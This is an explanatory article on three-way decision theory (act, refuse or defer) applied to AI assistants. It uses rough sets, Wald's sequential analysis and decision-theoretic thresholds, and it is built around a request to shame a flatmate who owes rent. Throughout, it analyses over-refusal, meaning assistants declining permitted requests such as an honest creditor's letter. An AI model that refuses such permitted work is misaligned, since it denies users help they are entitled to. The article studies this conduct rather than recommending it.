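# Three-way decisions for AI systems: when to act, refuse or defer

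## The choice to act, refuse or defer

In decision theory and computer science, a three-way decision is a choice between accepting a case, rejecting it and leaving it undecided for now. The third option is also called abstention, deferral, non-commitment or suspended judgment, and statisticians have studied it since the 1940s. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers write rules for AI systems in vague words such as "harassing" and "unfair", so the systems keep receiving requests that the rules do not settle.

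Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for help with a message to a former flatmate, Martin Keller. The user says Keller moved out owing three months' rent and no longer answers. The user wants a harsh message that calls Keller a thief and makes him feel ashamed. The assistant's rules forbid harassment. An earlier usage policy from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, similarly forbade using them to "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass, or celebrate the suffering of individuals".

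Taken literally, the word "shame" covers the request. But people often write stern letters to debtors, and few would call one such letter harassment. The assistant also cannot tell whether the debt exists, whether this is the first message or one of many, or whether Keller has asked the user to stop.

If the only options are to write the message or decline, either one can be a mistake. If the user has been hounding Keller for weeks, an assistant that writes the message helps to hurt someone who is not in the conversation and cannot object. Declining when the user's story is true withholds ordinary help and treats a creditor as a bully. This second mistake is easier to overlook because only the user sees it, but it still does harm. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in its current version, describes itself as a balance between enabling beneficial uses and mitigating harms, and no balance would be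 needed if refusing had no downside.

A stricter two-way rule protects more people in Keller's position but turns away more honest creditors. Deng and Yao (2014) argue more generally that a single cut-off between acceptance and rejection may be the wrong tool when evidence is incomplete or uncertain. The assistant could instead ask whether the user has written to Keller before and what Keller replied, which the user can answer in half a minute.

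Developers already recommend such questions in some situations. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, tells the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Its example of a misunderstood task is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". Keller's case is a little different, because it is clear what the user wants but not whether the assistant may provide it.

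### Terms

To *act* is to carry out the request, here by writing the message. To *refuse* is to decline it. To *defer* is to do neither and pass the case on, either by asking the user a question or by sending it to a person, such as a moderator at the company that runs the assistant. *Abstaining* is broader than deferring because it covers any case where the system gives no verdict, whether or not anyone else then decides. A mail-sorting machine abstains when it leaves a smudged postcode digit unread, and it also defers if the envelope then goes to a clerk. If the assistant abstains and passes the case to nobody, it has in practice refused the user with the unpaid rent.

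An assistant could also write a milder letter than the user asked for. This still counts as acting, but on an altered request, so the choice to act, refuse or defer must be made separately for the milder letter.

A *vague concept* has *borderline cases*, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Forty threats in one night are harassment and one polite reminder about the rent is not, but the third message in a week that calls a debtor a thief is a borderline case. Two people could read everything that ever passed between the flatmates and still disagree about whether that message is harassment, so it is not borderline for lack of facts. Philosophers of vagueness dispute what such disagreement amounts to. The assistant ultimately has to apply the concept "permissible", which is vague because the words in the rule are vague.

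The *probability given the evidence* is how likely something is based on what the system has observed, rather than on everything that is true. Suppose moderators reviewed past requests with the same visible properties as this one (an angry tone, a named private person, a debt) and judged eight in ten of them permissible. On that evidence, the new request has an 80 percent probability of being permissible. If the assistant could also see that Keller had asked the user to stop, it would compare the request with a different set of past cases, and the probability would change.

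A *loss* is a number for how bad an action is in a given state of the world. In an invented example, the loss is 10 for writing a message that is harassment, 4 for refusing one that is permissible, and 0 for writing a permissible message or refusing harassment. Deferring has a loss of 1 in both states because of the delay and trouble. The *expected loss* of an action is its average loss, weighted by the probability of each state. If the message has an 80% chance of being permissible, writing it has an expected loss of 2 (0.2 × 10), and refusing has an expected loss of 3.2 (0.8 × 4).

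| Similar requests judged permissible | Expected loss of acting | Expected loss of refusing | Expected loss of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 in 100 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1 |
| 80 in 100 | 2 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 10 in 100 | 9 | 0.4 | 1 |

Deferring has the lowest expected loss only in the middle row. In the top row the assistant is still unsure, since one such message in twenty is harassment, but not unsure enough to justify a question. If the loss from deferring rose from 1 to 3, say because the moderators had a long queue, deferring would not have the lowest expected loss at any probability. The better of acting and refusing has an expected loss of at most about 2.9, which occurs at a probability of about five in seven, where the two are equal.

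Choosing the figures 10 and 4 also requires a moral judgment, because it means weighing a harm to Keller against a harm to the user. Data about past messages can't determine how much one person's harm should count relative to another's.

### Two origins of the third option

The older of the two traditions is statistical decision theory, and one branch of it began with a wartime problem about ammunition. QuantEcon's lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* gives the history. The US Navy wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better, so it fired them in pairs. The standard test fixed the number of pairs beforehand, say at 1,000. Design A counted as superior if it won more than 53 percent of them, design B if A won less than 47 percent, and neither if the result fell in between.

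A Navy captain, Garret L. Schuyler, objected that a seasoned ordnance officer would often see the answer after a few hundred rounds, and the rest were wasted. The economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis could not fully solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald's solution, published in 1947 as *Sequential Analysis*, lets the tester accept the hypothesis, reject it, or make one more observation after each result.

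The old test also had a middle outcome, but it came only after the firing was over. Wald's third option is to collect more evidence. The amount needed depends on how well the evidence separates the two possibilities. In one QuantEcon simulation of Wald's rule, with two sources of data that were fairly easy to tell apart, the rule needed 1.59 observations on average. Its two error rates were 1.2 and 2.2 percent, against targets of 5 and 10 percent. More similar sources require more observations. Likewise, a question to the user is worth asking if harassers and honest creditors would tend to answer it differently.

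C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, brought the option of leaving a case undecided to machine classification. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the reading of worn or badly printed characters as a statistical decision. The best system was the one with the lowest expected loss or, by another criterion, the fewest errors for a given share of characters left unread. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the tradeoff between errors and unread characters. Chow's rule leaves a case undecided when the probability of the most likely answer is below a set threshold.

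Statisticians call this the *reject option*, where "reject" means withholding a verdict, not refusing a request. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) survey research on it in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. They note that ordinary models always make a prediction, even one that is likely to be wrong, and they distinguish two reasons to withhold it. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the same distinction: *ambiguity rejection* applies where the correct label is itself ambiguous, and *novelty rejection* where the system had little or no training data. The message to Keller looks like a case of ambiguity, but the same message in slang missing from the training data would be a case of novelty.

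The second tradition starts from tables of data. The Polish computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak introduced *rough sets* in 1982. Their founding assumption, as he puts it in *Data Analysis with Rough Set Theory*, is that every object comes with some information about it. Objects with the same information are indiscernible. If two requests agree on every *feature*, meaning every property the system can observe, but only one is permissible, no rule that uses only those features can separate them. Pawlak's theory places such cases in a *boundary region*, between the cases that certainly fall under the concept, here permissibility, and those that certainly do not.

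Pawlak and Grzymala-Busse (1995) write in *Rough Sets* that one of the main advantages of rough set theory is that it needs no preliminary or additional information about the data, such as a probability distribution or the grades of membership that fuzzy set theory uses.

Pawlak's regions describe what the data establish, and for years researchers read them that way, speaking of "certain" and "possible" rules. In 2009 Yiyu Yao, a computer scientist at the University of Regina in Canada, proposed reading them as decisions. Yao's *Three-Way Decision* pairs the positive region with acceptance, the negative region with rejection, and the boundary with an abstention or delayed decision that "warrants a further investigation". Yao made the change because newer, probabilistic versions of the theory can place a case in the positive region when it is very probably a member, so "certain" no longer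 describes that region, whereas "accept" still does.

The idea of three-way decisions came from rough sets but now applies more broadly. The University of Regina's web page *A Theory of Three-way Decisions* describes rough sets as only one of several ways to divide cases into three regions.

### The question

Yao's work combines the two traditions. A companion page, *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, presents the newer model's two cut-offs as levels of tolerance for wrong acceptance and wrong rejection, calculated from losses. Yao describes the method as the "well established Bayesian decision procedure", which chooses the action with the lowest expected loss given the evidence. Yao also points to earlier statistical work with a similar three-way choice. In one example, an environmental manager can act as if there is a problem, act as if there is none,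 or act as if the information is not yet sufficient.

*Bayesian abstention* means withholding a verdict whenever doing so has the lowest expected loss, as in the middle row of the table above. If the boundary region in its most developed form is derived from probabilities and losses, it may be Bayesian abstention under another name.

Pawlak's original boundary is not open to the suspicion, since it uses neither probabilities nor losses. That looks attractive for normative concepts, because there is no agreed number for how bad it is to help humiliate a man over three months' rent. But a boundary without losses does not distinguish trivial doubts from grave ones, and in the table that difference determined when a question was worth asking.

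The question is whether the rough set boundary gives a principled reason to defer on vague normative concepts, or whether Bayesian abstention already covers this. As well as showing that the system is unsure, a principled reason would have to identify the cases that someone else ought to decide and explain why they ought to decide them.

Whether a system should act, refuse or defer depends on what it can observe. Two users might send the request about Keller in exactly the same words, though one is writing to Keller for the first time and the other has already sent fourteen messages that Keller has begged them to stop sending. An assistant that sees only the current request must treat both users alike. If it can also see the earlier messages, it can write the first user's letter and refuse the second's, and no moderator needs to review either. Companies sometimes add information about the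 user for a similar purpose. For example, Anthropic may offer programs in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences that let users apply for adjusted safeguards, so the safeguards applied to the same request can depend on who sends it.

With a third user, the assistant knows everything relevant. The debt is real, this is the third message in a week, and every sentence in it is true, but the message is cruel. More features will not help, because the remaining doubt is whether the word "harassment" covers this message. The request seems to deserve a human judgment, but Pawlak's boundary might not contain it. That boundary holds cases that the system cannot tell apart, and a system with the full history may well be able to tell this request from every other it has seen. If the system sees only the text of the request, its boundary will instead contain many messages that anyone who knew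 the history could settle at once.

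## How rough sets sort cases into three regions

Pawlak's method starts from a record of past cases. Suppose reviewers at the company that runs the assistant have looked back over 40 requests for help with a message about a named person. For each request they noted two features: whether the target is a public figure or a private person, and whether the tone is critical or hostile. They also noted whether they judged the request permissible. A letter telling a city councillor that her parking scheme has emptied the high street would be recorded as public and critical. The message to Keller would be recorded as private and hostile, and the record would not show that he owes rent.

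### From a table to granules

Rough set researchers call such a record an *information table*. Each row is a case, each column is a feature, and each cell holds that case's value for that feature. Pawlak and Skowron (2007), in *Rudiments of rough sets*, write the table as a pair (U, A), where U is the finite set of cases and A is the set of features. They treat each feature a as a function, so a(x) is its value for case x. If x is the letter to the councillor, tone(x) = critical. A table that also has a column for the verdict is a *decision table*.

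B is a set of features chosen from A. Two cases x and y are *indiscernible* with respect to B if a(x) = a(y) for every feature a in B. Here B contains target and tone but not the verdict, because the assistant won't have a verdict when a new request arrives.

Indiscernibility is an equivalence relation. Every case matches itself, matching works in both directions, and two cases that match the same third case match each other. It therefore divides U into groups that do not overlap. These are the *granules*, and the granule of a case x is

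B(x) = {y ∈ U : a(y) = a(x) for every a ∈ B},

in words, all the cases that look the same as x on the chosen features. Two features with two values each allow at most four granules. In this invented table each of the four holds ten requests.

| Target | Tone | Requests | Permissible | Not permissible | Region under Pawlak's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Critical | 10 | 10 | 0 | Positive |
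| Public | Hostile | 10 | 7 | 3 | Boundary |
| Private | Critical | 10 | 5 | 5 | Boundary |
| Private | Hostile | 10 | 1 | 9 | Boundary |

The reviewers had some reason to approve seven hostile messages about public figures and reject three, but the messages' target and tone don't reveal it.

### Two approximations and three regions

Let X be the set of permissible requests, 23 of the 40. No rule that uses only target and tone can pick out exactly those 23, so Pawlak brackets X between two sets that such a rule can pick out:

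lower(X) = {x ∈ U : B(x) ⊆ X}

upper(X) = {x ∈ U : B(x) ∩ X ≠ ∅}

The *lower approximation* contains a request if every request in its granule is permissible. The *upper approximation* contains a request if at least one request in its granule is permissible. In the table, the lower approximation is the ten public and critical requests. The upper approximation is all 40 requests, since even the private and hostile granule contains one permissible request.

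The three regions follow by subtraction:

POS(X) = lower(X)

BND(X) = upper(X) − lower(X)

NEG(X) = U − upper(X)

A case is in the boundary if its granule contains both permissible and impermissible requests. It is in the negative region if its granule contains no permissible requests, which is the same as being in the lower approximation of "not permissible". If the assistant follows Pawlak's rule and treats the regions as decisions, it acts on 10 requests, refuses none and defers 30.

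Pawlak and Skowron call a concept like this one *externally indefinable*. The features can establish that some cases fall under it, but never that a case falls outside it. This is awkward for an assistant with a harassment rule, because the rule never produces a refusal, even for hostile messages about private people, although the reviewers turned down nine in ten of them.

Pawlak and Skowron also define the *accuracy* of an approximation as the size of the lower approximation divided by the size of the upper one. For "permissible" it is 10/40, or 0.25. For "not permissible" it is zero, because no granule consists entirely of impermissible requests. Both figures come from the same table, with the same 30 deferrals, so an accuracy score means little unless you know which concept it measures. Another of their measures, one minus the share of cases in the boundary, is 0.25 for both concepts.

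### Why the rule makes no errors on the table

Under Pawlak's rule, the system acts only when every request in a granule is permissible, refuses only when none is, and defers otherwise. It therefore never acts on an impermissible request in the table or refuses a permissible one, whatever the verdicts are. This follows from the definitions alone, so it isn't evidence that target and tone are good features. With useless features, the system would still make no errors, because it would defer every request.

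The drawback is that a single exception can move a whole granule to another region. If the reviewers reversed their verdict on one of the ten public and critical requests, all ten would leave the positive region, and the assistant would defer all 40 requests. If they had instead turned down the one permissible request in the private and hostile granule, the assistant would refuse ten and defer 20. That request may have been a stern letter to a debtor, or a reviewer may have clicked the wrong button, but the rule gives the same result in either case.

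A medical example from Pawlak and Grzymala-Busse shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Six patients have two recorded features, headache and temperature, and a diagnosis of flu or no flu. The two features are enough to determine every diagnosis, and every patient with a very high temperature has flu. Two more patients are then added. The first has flu, but an earlier patient with the same features, no headache and a high temperature, did not. The second does not have flu, but an earlier patient who also had no headache and a very high temperature did. These four patients are now in the boundary, and a very high temperature means flu with certainty only for patients who also have a headache.

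Once a granule contains both verdicts, it stays in the boundary however many requests the reviewers add, unless they correct an old verdict or change the features. Adding requests can, however, move other granules into the boundary. Suppose that two percent of the requests in some granule are exceptions and that they turn up at random. A sample of ten requests has an 82 percent chance of containing no exception, and a sample of 100 has a 13 percent chance. An assistant with the larger sample is therefore more likely to defer than one with the smaller sample, although both face the same kind of request.

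Small granules have the opposite problem. A granule containing a single permissible request and nothing else goes in the positive region, just as one containing a thousand would. Even ten out of ten is weaker evidence than it looks, because if one in ten public and critical requests were impermissible, a sample of ten would still contain only permissible ones about a third of the time. The table is only a sample of the requests that will ever arrive, and the definitions guarantee nothing about cases outside it. As Pawlak and Skowron point out in *Rough sets: Some extensions* (2007), extending the regions to those cases takes inductive reasoning.

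Rules that are certain for past cases may not be certain for new ones. Pawlak and Grzymala-Busse report a study of 122 patients who had surgery for duodenal ulcers. The researchers derived 44 rules from the lower approximations of "good result" and "bad result" and applied them to 70 new patients. The share of good results rose from 82 to 93 percent, which is a useful gain but still short of certainty.

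### Several vague words in one rule

The size of the boundary also depends on which concept the assistant is approximating. Usage policies tend to list several vague words together, and an assistant could check a request against each word separately or against the whole list. Suppose a different granule holds ten requests, and the reviewers found that six were harassing, the other four were defamatory, and none were both. The granule is in the boundary of both "harassing" and "defamatory" when each word is checked separately. It is in the lower approximation of "harassing or defamatory", because all ten requests are one or the other.

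An assistant that took the words one at a time, and deferred whenever any of them was in doubt, would send all ten to a person. But the only open question is which rule the message breaks, and the assistant could refuse without knowing the answer. In symbols, for any two concepts X and Y,

lower(X) ∪ lower(Y) ⊆ lower(X ∪ Y),

and the right-hand side can be larger. So the assistant should form the regions for "permissible" directly. Regions for the separate words, stitched together afterwards, can contain deferrals that nobody needs.

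### From exact inclusion to an ordered scale

Pawlak's rule asks whether a granule lies wholly inside X, partly inside or wholly outside. It ignores the difference between seven permissible requests in ten and one in ten. The natural measure of that difference is the share of the granule that is permissible:

P(X | B(x)) = |B(x) ∩ X| / |B(x)|,

where the vertical bars around a set stand for the number of cases in it. Pawlak (2005), in *A Treatise on Rough Sets*, calls this share *rough membership* and reads it as the probability that x belongs to X, given its features. The four granules have shares of 1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. A share of 1 means the positive region, 0 the negative region, and anything in between the boundary.

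The *Treatise* and *Rudiments of rough sets* both print the membership formula with the size of X as the denominator instead of the size of the granule. This must be a slip, because it would give the public and critical requests a membership of 10/23, when both papers state that cases in the lower approximation have a membership of 1. *Three-Way Decisions-Based Conflict Analysis Models* (Lang, 2019) divides by the size of the granule.

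In 2012 Yao published a general theory in which the three regions no longer depend on granules. It needs only an *evaluation*, a function v that gives each case a value on some ordered scale L. Whoever designs the system designates some values for acceptance, L⁺, and others for rejection, L⁻, with no value in both sets. The rule is then:

- accept x if v(x) ∈ L⁺;
- reject x if v(x) ∈ L⁻;
- otherwise make no commitment.

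The designated values must respect the order of the scale, so if one value is good enough for acceptance, every better value must be too. The scale doesn't have to be numeric. Reviewers could grade requests as "fine", "mostly fine", "doubtful" or "bad". If "fine" is designated for acceptance and "bad" for rejection, the assistant would defer requests with the middle two grades.

Pawlak's rule is the special case in which the evaluation is the share of permissible requests, L⁺ contains only 1 and L⁻ contains only 0. Lang states the probabilistic version with two thresholds, α and β, where 0 ≤ β < α ≤ 1. The assistant acts if the share is at least α, refuses if it is at most β, and defers in between. Pawlak's rule sets α = 1 and β = 0. Raising β to 0.1 would make the assistant refuse all ten private and hostile requests, nine rightly and one wrongly.

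The general theory has no rule for choosing the evaluation or the designated values. A designer could declare almost any set of requests "uncommitted" by picking a suitable scale, and the result would still be a three-way decision in Yao's sense. Any principled reason to defer has to come from whatever justifies those choices. The losses from errors are one possible justification, and the probabilistic model derives α and β from them.

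### Separate evaluations for acceptance and rejection

A single scale works only if whatever counts in favour of acceptance counts equally against rejection. That is often not the case for requests like the one about Keller. A tenancy agreement that proves the debt is a reason to help the user, while a message in which Keller asks the user to stop writing is a reason not to. Neither document cancels the other, and a request can come with both or neither.

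Another version of Yao's theory therefore uses two evaluations. An acceptance evaluation v_a measures the case for accepting, a rejection evaluation v_r measures the case for rejecting, and each has its own scale and its own designated values, L_a⁺ and L_r⁻. The regions are:

POS = {x : v_a(x) ∈ L_a⁺ and v_r(x) ∉ L_r⁻}

NEG = {x : v_a(x) ∉ L_a⁺ and v_r(x) ∈ L_r⁻}

BND = all remaining cases

Deng, Yao and Yao (2014) explain this version as a pair of two-way decisions, one between accepting and not accepting, the other between rejecting and not rejecting. In an ordinary two-way decision, not accepting a case means rejecting it. They drop that assumption, so a case can be neither accepted nor rejected. A case can also pass the tests for both acceptance and rejection, and the boundary region has to include both kinds of case.

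| | Strong case against helping | No strong case against helping |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong case for helping** | Defer: the evidence conflicts | Act |
| **No strong case for helping** | Refuse | Defer: there is too little evidence |

Counting precedents puts the 40 requests in this form and gives exactly Pawlak's regions. Let v_a be the number of permissible requests in a granule and v_r the number of impermissible ones, and let one precedent be enough to pass either test. The public and critical granule has counts of 10 and 0, so it is in the positive region. The other three have counts of 7 and 3, 5 and 5, and 1 and 9, so they pass both tests and are in the boundary.

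Now suppose a request has a joking tone, a value that appears nowhere in the table, so its counts are 0 and 0. Pawlak's definitions don't cover it, because every granule in the table contains at least one case with a verdict, and the share of permissible requests would be zero divided by zero. The more general two-evaluation version puts it in the boundary. That boundary therefore includes cases with no precedents as well as Pawlak's boundary cases, which all have precedents on both sides. Statisticians draw a similar distinction between novelty and ambiguity when a classifier withholds a verdict.

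Lang applies two evaluations to political conflicts, using a stylised table by Pawlak that lists the positions of six Middle Eastern parties on five issues. In one of the models Lang covers, acceptance is the share of a package of issues that a party supports, and rejection is the share it opposes. Suppose the package consists of an autonomous Palestinian state and Israeli military outposts on the Golan Heights. In the table, Israel opposes the state and supports the outposts, while Egypt, Palestine and Syria take the reverse positions. Jordan and Saudi Arabia are neutral on both. If any share above 0.4 counts as enough, all six parties are in the boundary, four because they support half of the package and oppose the other half, and two because they neither support nor oppose any of it. A mediator told only that all six are in the boundary would not know that four of them oppose part of the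 package.

The assistant loses the same information if its only output is "defer". Asking about the tenancy agreement and earlier messages may settle the matter when the user has supplied neither. If the user has supplied the agreement and Keller's plea to be left alone, asking for more documents is unlikely to help, and somebody has to decide which of the two should count for more. The two evaluations distinguish these situations, so an assistant that kept both values could ask the user a question in the first case and send the second to a moderator.

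## How the costs of errors set the two thresholds

Raising α and lowering β makes the assistant defer more requests, but the general theory doesn't specify where to set either threshold. The *decision-theoretic rough set*, a model from the early 1990s, calculates both from losses. Yao's *Decision-Theoretic Rough Set Models* compares it with the *variable precision* model of the same period, in which users supply the thresholds themselves. The two models produce the same regions when given the same thresholds. But users had no systematic method for choosing thresholds by hand, and Yao notes that many researchers resorted to trial and error.

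### Six losses

A request is either permissible or not, and the assistant can act, defer or refuse. That makes six combinations, each with its own loss. The figures here are the invented ones from the first Keller example.

| | Request is permissible | Request is not permissible |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | λPP = 0 | λPN = 10 |
| **Defer** | λBP = 1 | λBN = 1 |
| **Refuse** | λNP = 4 | λNN = 0 |

The first letter after λ stands for the region and its action: P for positive (act), B for boundary (defer), and N for negative (refuse). The second letter is P if the request is actually permissible and N if it is not. So λPN is the loss from acting on an impermissible request, and λNP is the loss from refusing a permissible one.

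Let p be the share of permissible requests in a granule, which serves as the probability that a new request with the same features is permissible. The expected losses are:

R(act) = λPP·p + λPN·(1 − p) = 10(1 − p)

R(defer) = λBP·p + λBN·(1 − p) = 1

R(refuse) = λNP·p + λNN·(1 − p) = 4p

The assistant takes whichever action has the smallest expected loss. Yao's derivation assumes that the losses come in a certain order:

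λPP ≤ λBP < λNP and λNN ≤ λBN < λPN

For a permissible request, acting is at least as good as deferring, and deferring is better than refusing. For an impermissible request, the order is reversed. These orderings are usually reasonable, but they can fail. If a moderator takes two weeks to answer and the user needs the letter by Friday, an honest creditor may be better off with an immediate refusal, which leaves time to write the letter without help. Deferring on a permissible request would then be worse than refusing it (λBP > λNP), and the assistant would have no reason to defer at any probability above zero that the request is permissible.

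### Deriving α and β

Liu, Yao and Li (2011), in *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets*, compare the actions two at a time. Acting is at least as good as deferring when

λPP·p + λPN·(1 − p) ≤ λBP·p + λBN·(1 − p).

Collecting the terms gives

(λPN − λBN)(1 − p) ≤ (λBP − λPP)·p.

The left side is the extra harm from acting rather than deferring if the request turns out to be impermissible, multiplied by the chance of that. The right side is the extra loss from deferring rather than acting if the request is fine, multiplied by the chance of that. Solving for p gives p ≥ α, where

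α = (λPN − λBN) / ((λPN − λBN) + (λBP − λPP)).

The same steps for refusing and deferring give p ≤ β, where

β = (λBN − λNN) / ((λBN − λNN) + (λNP − λBP)).

With the figures in the table, α = 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 and β = 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. The assistant acts if at least 90 percent of the granule is permissible, refuses if at most 25 percent is, and defers in between.

The comparison between acting and refusing gives one more cut-off,

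γ = (λPN − λNN) / ((λPN − λNN) + (λNP − λPP)),

which is 10/14, or about 0.714, in the example. This is the best single threshold for an assistant that cannot defer. Liu and colleagues prove that γ lies between β and α whenever α is larger than β, so an assistant that can defer never needs it.

Deferring is the best action for some value of p only if α > β, which is the same as

(λPN − λBN)(λNP − λBP) > (λBP − λPP)(λBN − λNN).

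In the example, this inequality is 9 × 3 > 1 × 1. If the loss from deferring rises to 3, it becomes 7 × 1 > 3 × 3, which is false. The formulas then give α = 0.7 and β = 0.75, so no request can be above β and below α. In this situation, the rule in Jia and Liu (2019), *Rough Number–Based Three-Way Group Decisions and Application in Influenza Emergency Management*, is to drop the option to defer and use γ alone.

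The formulas become simpler if correct decisions cost nothing and deferring has the same loss d in both states:

α = 1 − d/λPN and β = d/λNP

Only the ratios between the losses affect the thresholds, so the losses need no natural unit. A designer can use one deferral as the unit and decide how many needless questions to honest users are acceptable to prevent one harassing message (here ten) or one wrongful refusal (here four). With two states, this is close to Chow's rule, which compares the loss from leaving a character unread with the loss from misreading it.

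The thresholds also imply how bad each error is compared with a deferral. A company that tells its assistant to act above 95 percent and refuse below 5 percent has implicitly decided, under the same simplifying assumptions, that each kind of error is as bad as twenty deferrals. That makes a wrongful refusal as bad as helping a harasser, which the company may not have intended.

### The 40 requests again

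The next table applies these losses to the four granules from the reviewers' record.

| Granule | p | Loss from acting | Loss from deferring | Loss from refusing | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, critical | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Act |
| Public, hostile | 0.7 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | Defer |
| Private, critical | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | Defer |
| Private, hostile | 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 0.4 | Refuse |

The assistant acts on 10 requests, defers 20 and refuses 10. Since the granules are the same size, the mean loss per request is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0.4)/4 = 0.60. Pawlak's rule, which defers the last granule as well, has a mean loss of 0.75. The best two-way rule acts only above 0.714, so it refuses everything except the public and critical requests. It refuses 13 permissible requests and has a mean loss of 1.30.

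These figures measure performance on the same record that supplied the probabilities, so they are weak evidence of how well the assistant would do on new requests. Liu and colleagues use the plain share only as a simple example of how to estimate the probability, and add that other methods may be more accurate. For a granule that contains a single permissible request, the plain share is 1, so the assistant would act. A common statistical precaution is to add one imaginary permissible request and one imaginary impermissible request to the count, which lowers p to 2/3, so the assistant would defer. The same correction leaves all four decisions in the table unchanged.

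The new rule is less fragile than Pawlak's. If one verdict among the ten public and critical requests were reversed, their share would fall to 0.9, which still meets α, so the assistant would still act.

The assistant now makes some errors knowingly. It refuses all ten private and hostile requests although one of them was permissible. In *Criteria for choosing a rough set model*, Herbert and Yao (2009) distinguish such decisions from certain ones. (This Yao is JingTao Yao, a colleague of Yiyu Yao at Regina.) They call a decision "pure immediate" when every case in the granule has the same correct answer, and they have separate names for acceptances and rejections that tolerate some loss. An assistant that recorded the difference could tell a user who appeals a refusal that some similar requests had been permissible.

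Whether those ten refusals are worthwhile depends on λBN, the easily overlooked cost of deferring an impermissible request. Compared with Pawlak's rule, refusing all ten makes the one honest user worse off by 3, since a refusal costs 4 and a deferral only 1, but it saves 9 by avoiding nine deferrals of impermissible requests. Part of that saving is the moderators' time, and part is the convenience of people who wanted help with harassment. If neither counted, λBN and β would both be 0, and the assistant should defer all ten.

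### Pawlak's rule as a limit

Yao shows that the thresholds are α = 1 and β = 0, which give Pawlak's original regions, when each of the two errors has a loss of 1 and everything else, including deferral, has a loss of 0. More generally, α is 1 when deferring a permissible request has the same loss as acting on it (λBP = λPP), and β is 0 when deferring an impermissible request has the same loss as refusing it (λBN = λNN).

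An assistant that uses Pawlak's regions to decide what to do therefore behaves as if asking a question or consulting a moderator carried no loss. If that were true, it would never have a reason to act or refuse, because deferring every request would also have an expected loss of zero. Under Pawlak's rule, the assistant acts on the public and critical requests only because the rule breaks that tie in favour of acting.

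The thresholds also approach 1 and 0 as both errors become far worse than a deferral. This might justify Pawlak's rule in some fields, but only where both errors are grave. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a deferral, β stays at 0.25 however bad it is to help a harasser.

Yao derives simple majority rule in the same way. If each error has a loss of 1 and each deferral a loss of 0.5, then α, β and γ all equal 0.5, and deferring is never better than both acting and refusing.

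### Changing one loss at a time

The next table changes one figure at a time. A change to the loss from deferring applies to permissible and impermissible requests alike.

| Change | α | β | Act | Defer | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.25 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Acting on an impermissible request: 10 to 50 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Acting on an impermissible request: 10 to 3 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
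| Refusing a permissible request: 4 to 20 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Refusing a permissible request: 4 to 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Deferring: 1 to 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Deferring: 1 to 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The loss from wrongly acting affects only α, and the loss from wrongly refusing affects only β. Suppose users complain that the assistant refuses too much, and the company responds by raising the loss it assigns to refusing a permissible request. The assistant will refuse less and ask more questions, but it won't write more letters. Likewise, if a company becomes more worried about harassment and raises the loss from wrongly acting, the assistant will defer more often but won't refuse more often. Under a two-way rule, either change would move requests directly between acting and refusing.

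All this assumes that deferring still costs 1 after the change. But if the reviewer sometimes approves harassment, the cost of deferring rises as the harassment gets worse.

The formulas allow α to fall below one half. According to Yao, α is at least one half only if the extra loss from acting rather than deferring on an impermissible request is at least as large as the extra loss from deferring rather than acting on a permissible one. If a designer rated harassment too low, at 1.5, the formulas would give an α of 0.33, and the assistant would act on requests that were twice as likely to be impermissible as permissible.

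Herbert and Yao describe shrinking the boundary as the major challenge in rough set analysis, and they say ambiguity can be reduced by collecting more information or by adjusting the losses or thresholds. Asking about earlier messages can show which requests are harassment. Raising the loss from deferring to 3 would also empty the boundary, but the assistant would know no more than before, and its mean loss, measured by the original losses, would more than double, from 0.60 to 1.30. A large boundary is a fault only if the assistant could learn more with little effort, or if the loss assigned to deferring was too low.

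### Who fills in the table

Liu and colleagues apply the model to oil exploration, where a company can invest in a field, leave it alone or investigate further. They replace losses with profits, splitting each entry into a revenue and a cost so that an investment manager can interpret it. Their eight invented types of oilfield have different thresholds because different amounts of money are at stake. At a 35 percent chance of oil, the company should invest in one type, investigate another further and leave a third alone.

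The oil company can estimate these figures from prices and drilling costs, and it bears the losses if its estimates are wrong. Liu and colleagues still call estimating losses a main difficulty in applying the model, and Herbert and Yao leave open what to do when nobody can provide them. Jia and Liu write that it is almost impossible to measure losses exactly with instruments or other technology, so experts usually have to supply them, as doctors do for the losses from a misdiagnosis.

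The harassment rule is also difficult because the losses fall on different people. The user bears the loss from a wrongful refusal, Keller bears most of the loss from a harassing message, and the company pays the moderators. Each might fill in the table differently, as in these invented examples.

| Who sets the losses | Acting on an impermissible request | Refusing a permissible request | Deferring | Act | Defer | Refuse |
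|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 3 | 6 | 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| The company, with a long moderation queue | 10 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Keller | 40 | 1.5 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Under all three tables, the assistant acts on the public and critical requests and refuses the private and hostile ones. So even the user's own losses lead to a refusal when only target and tone are recorded. The tables differ on the 20 requests in between. For hostile messages about public figures, the assistant writes them under the user's table, refuses under the company's and asks under Keller's. The company could not determine whose table to use by learning more about those messages.

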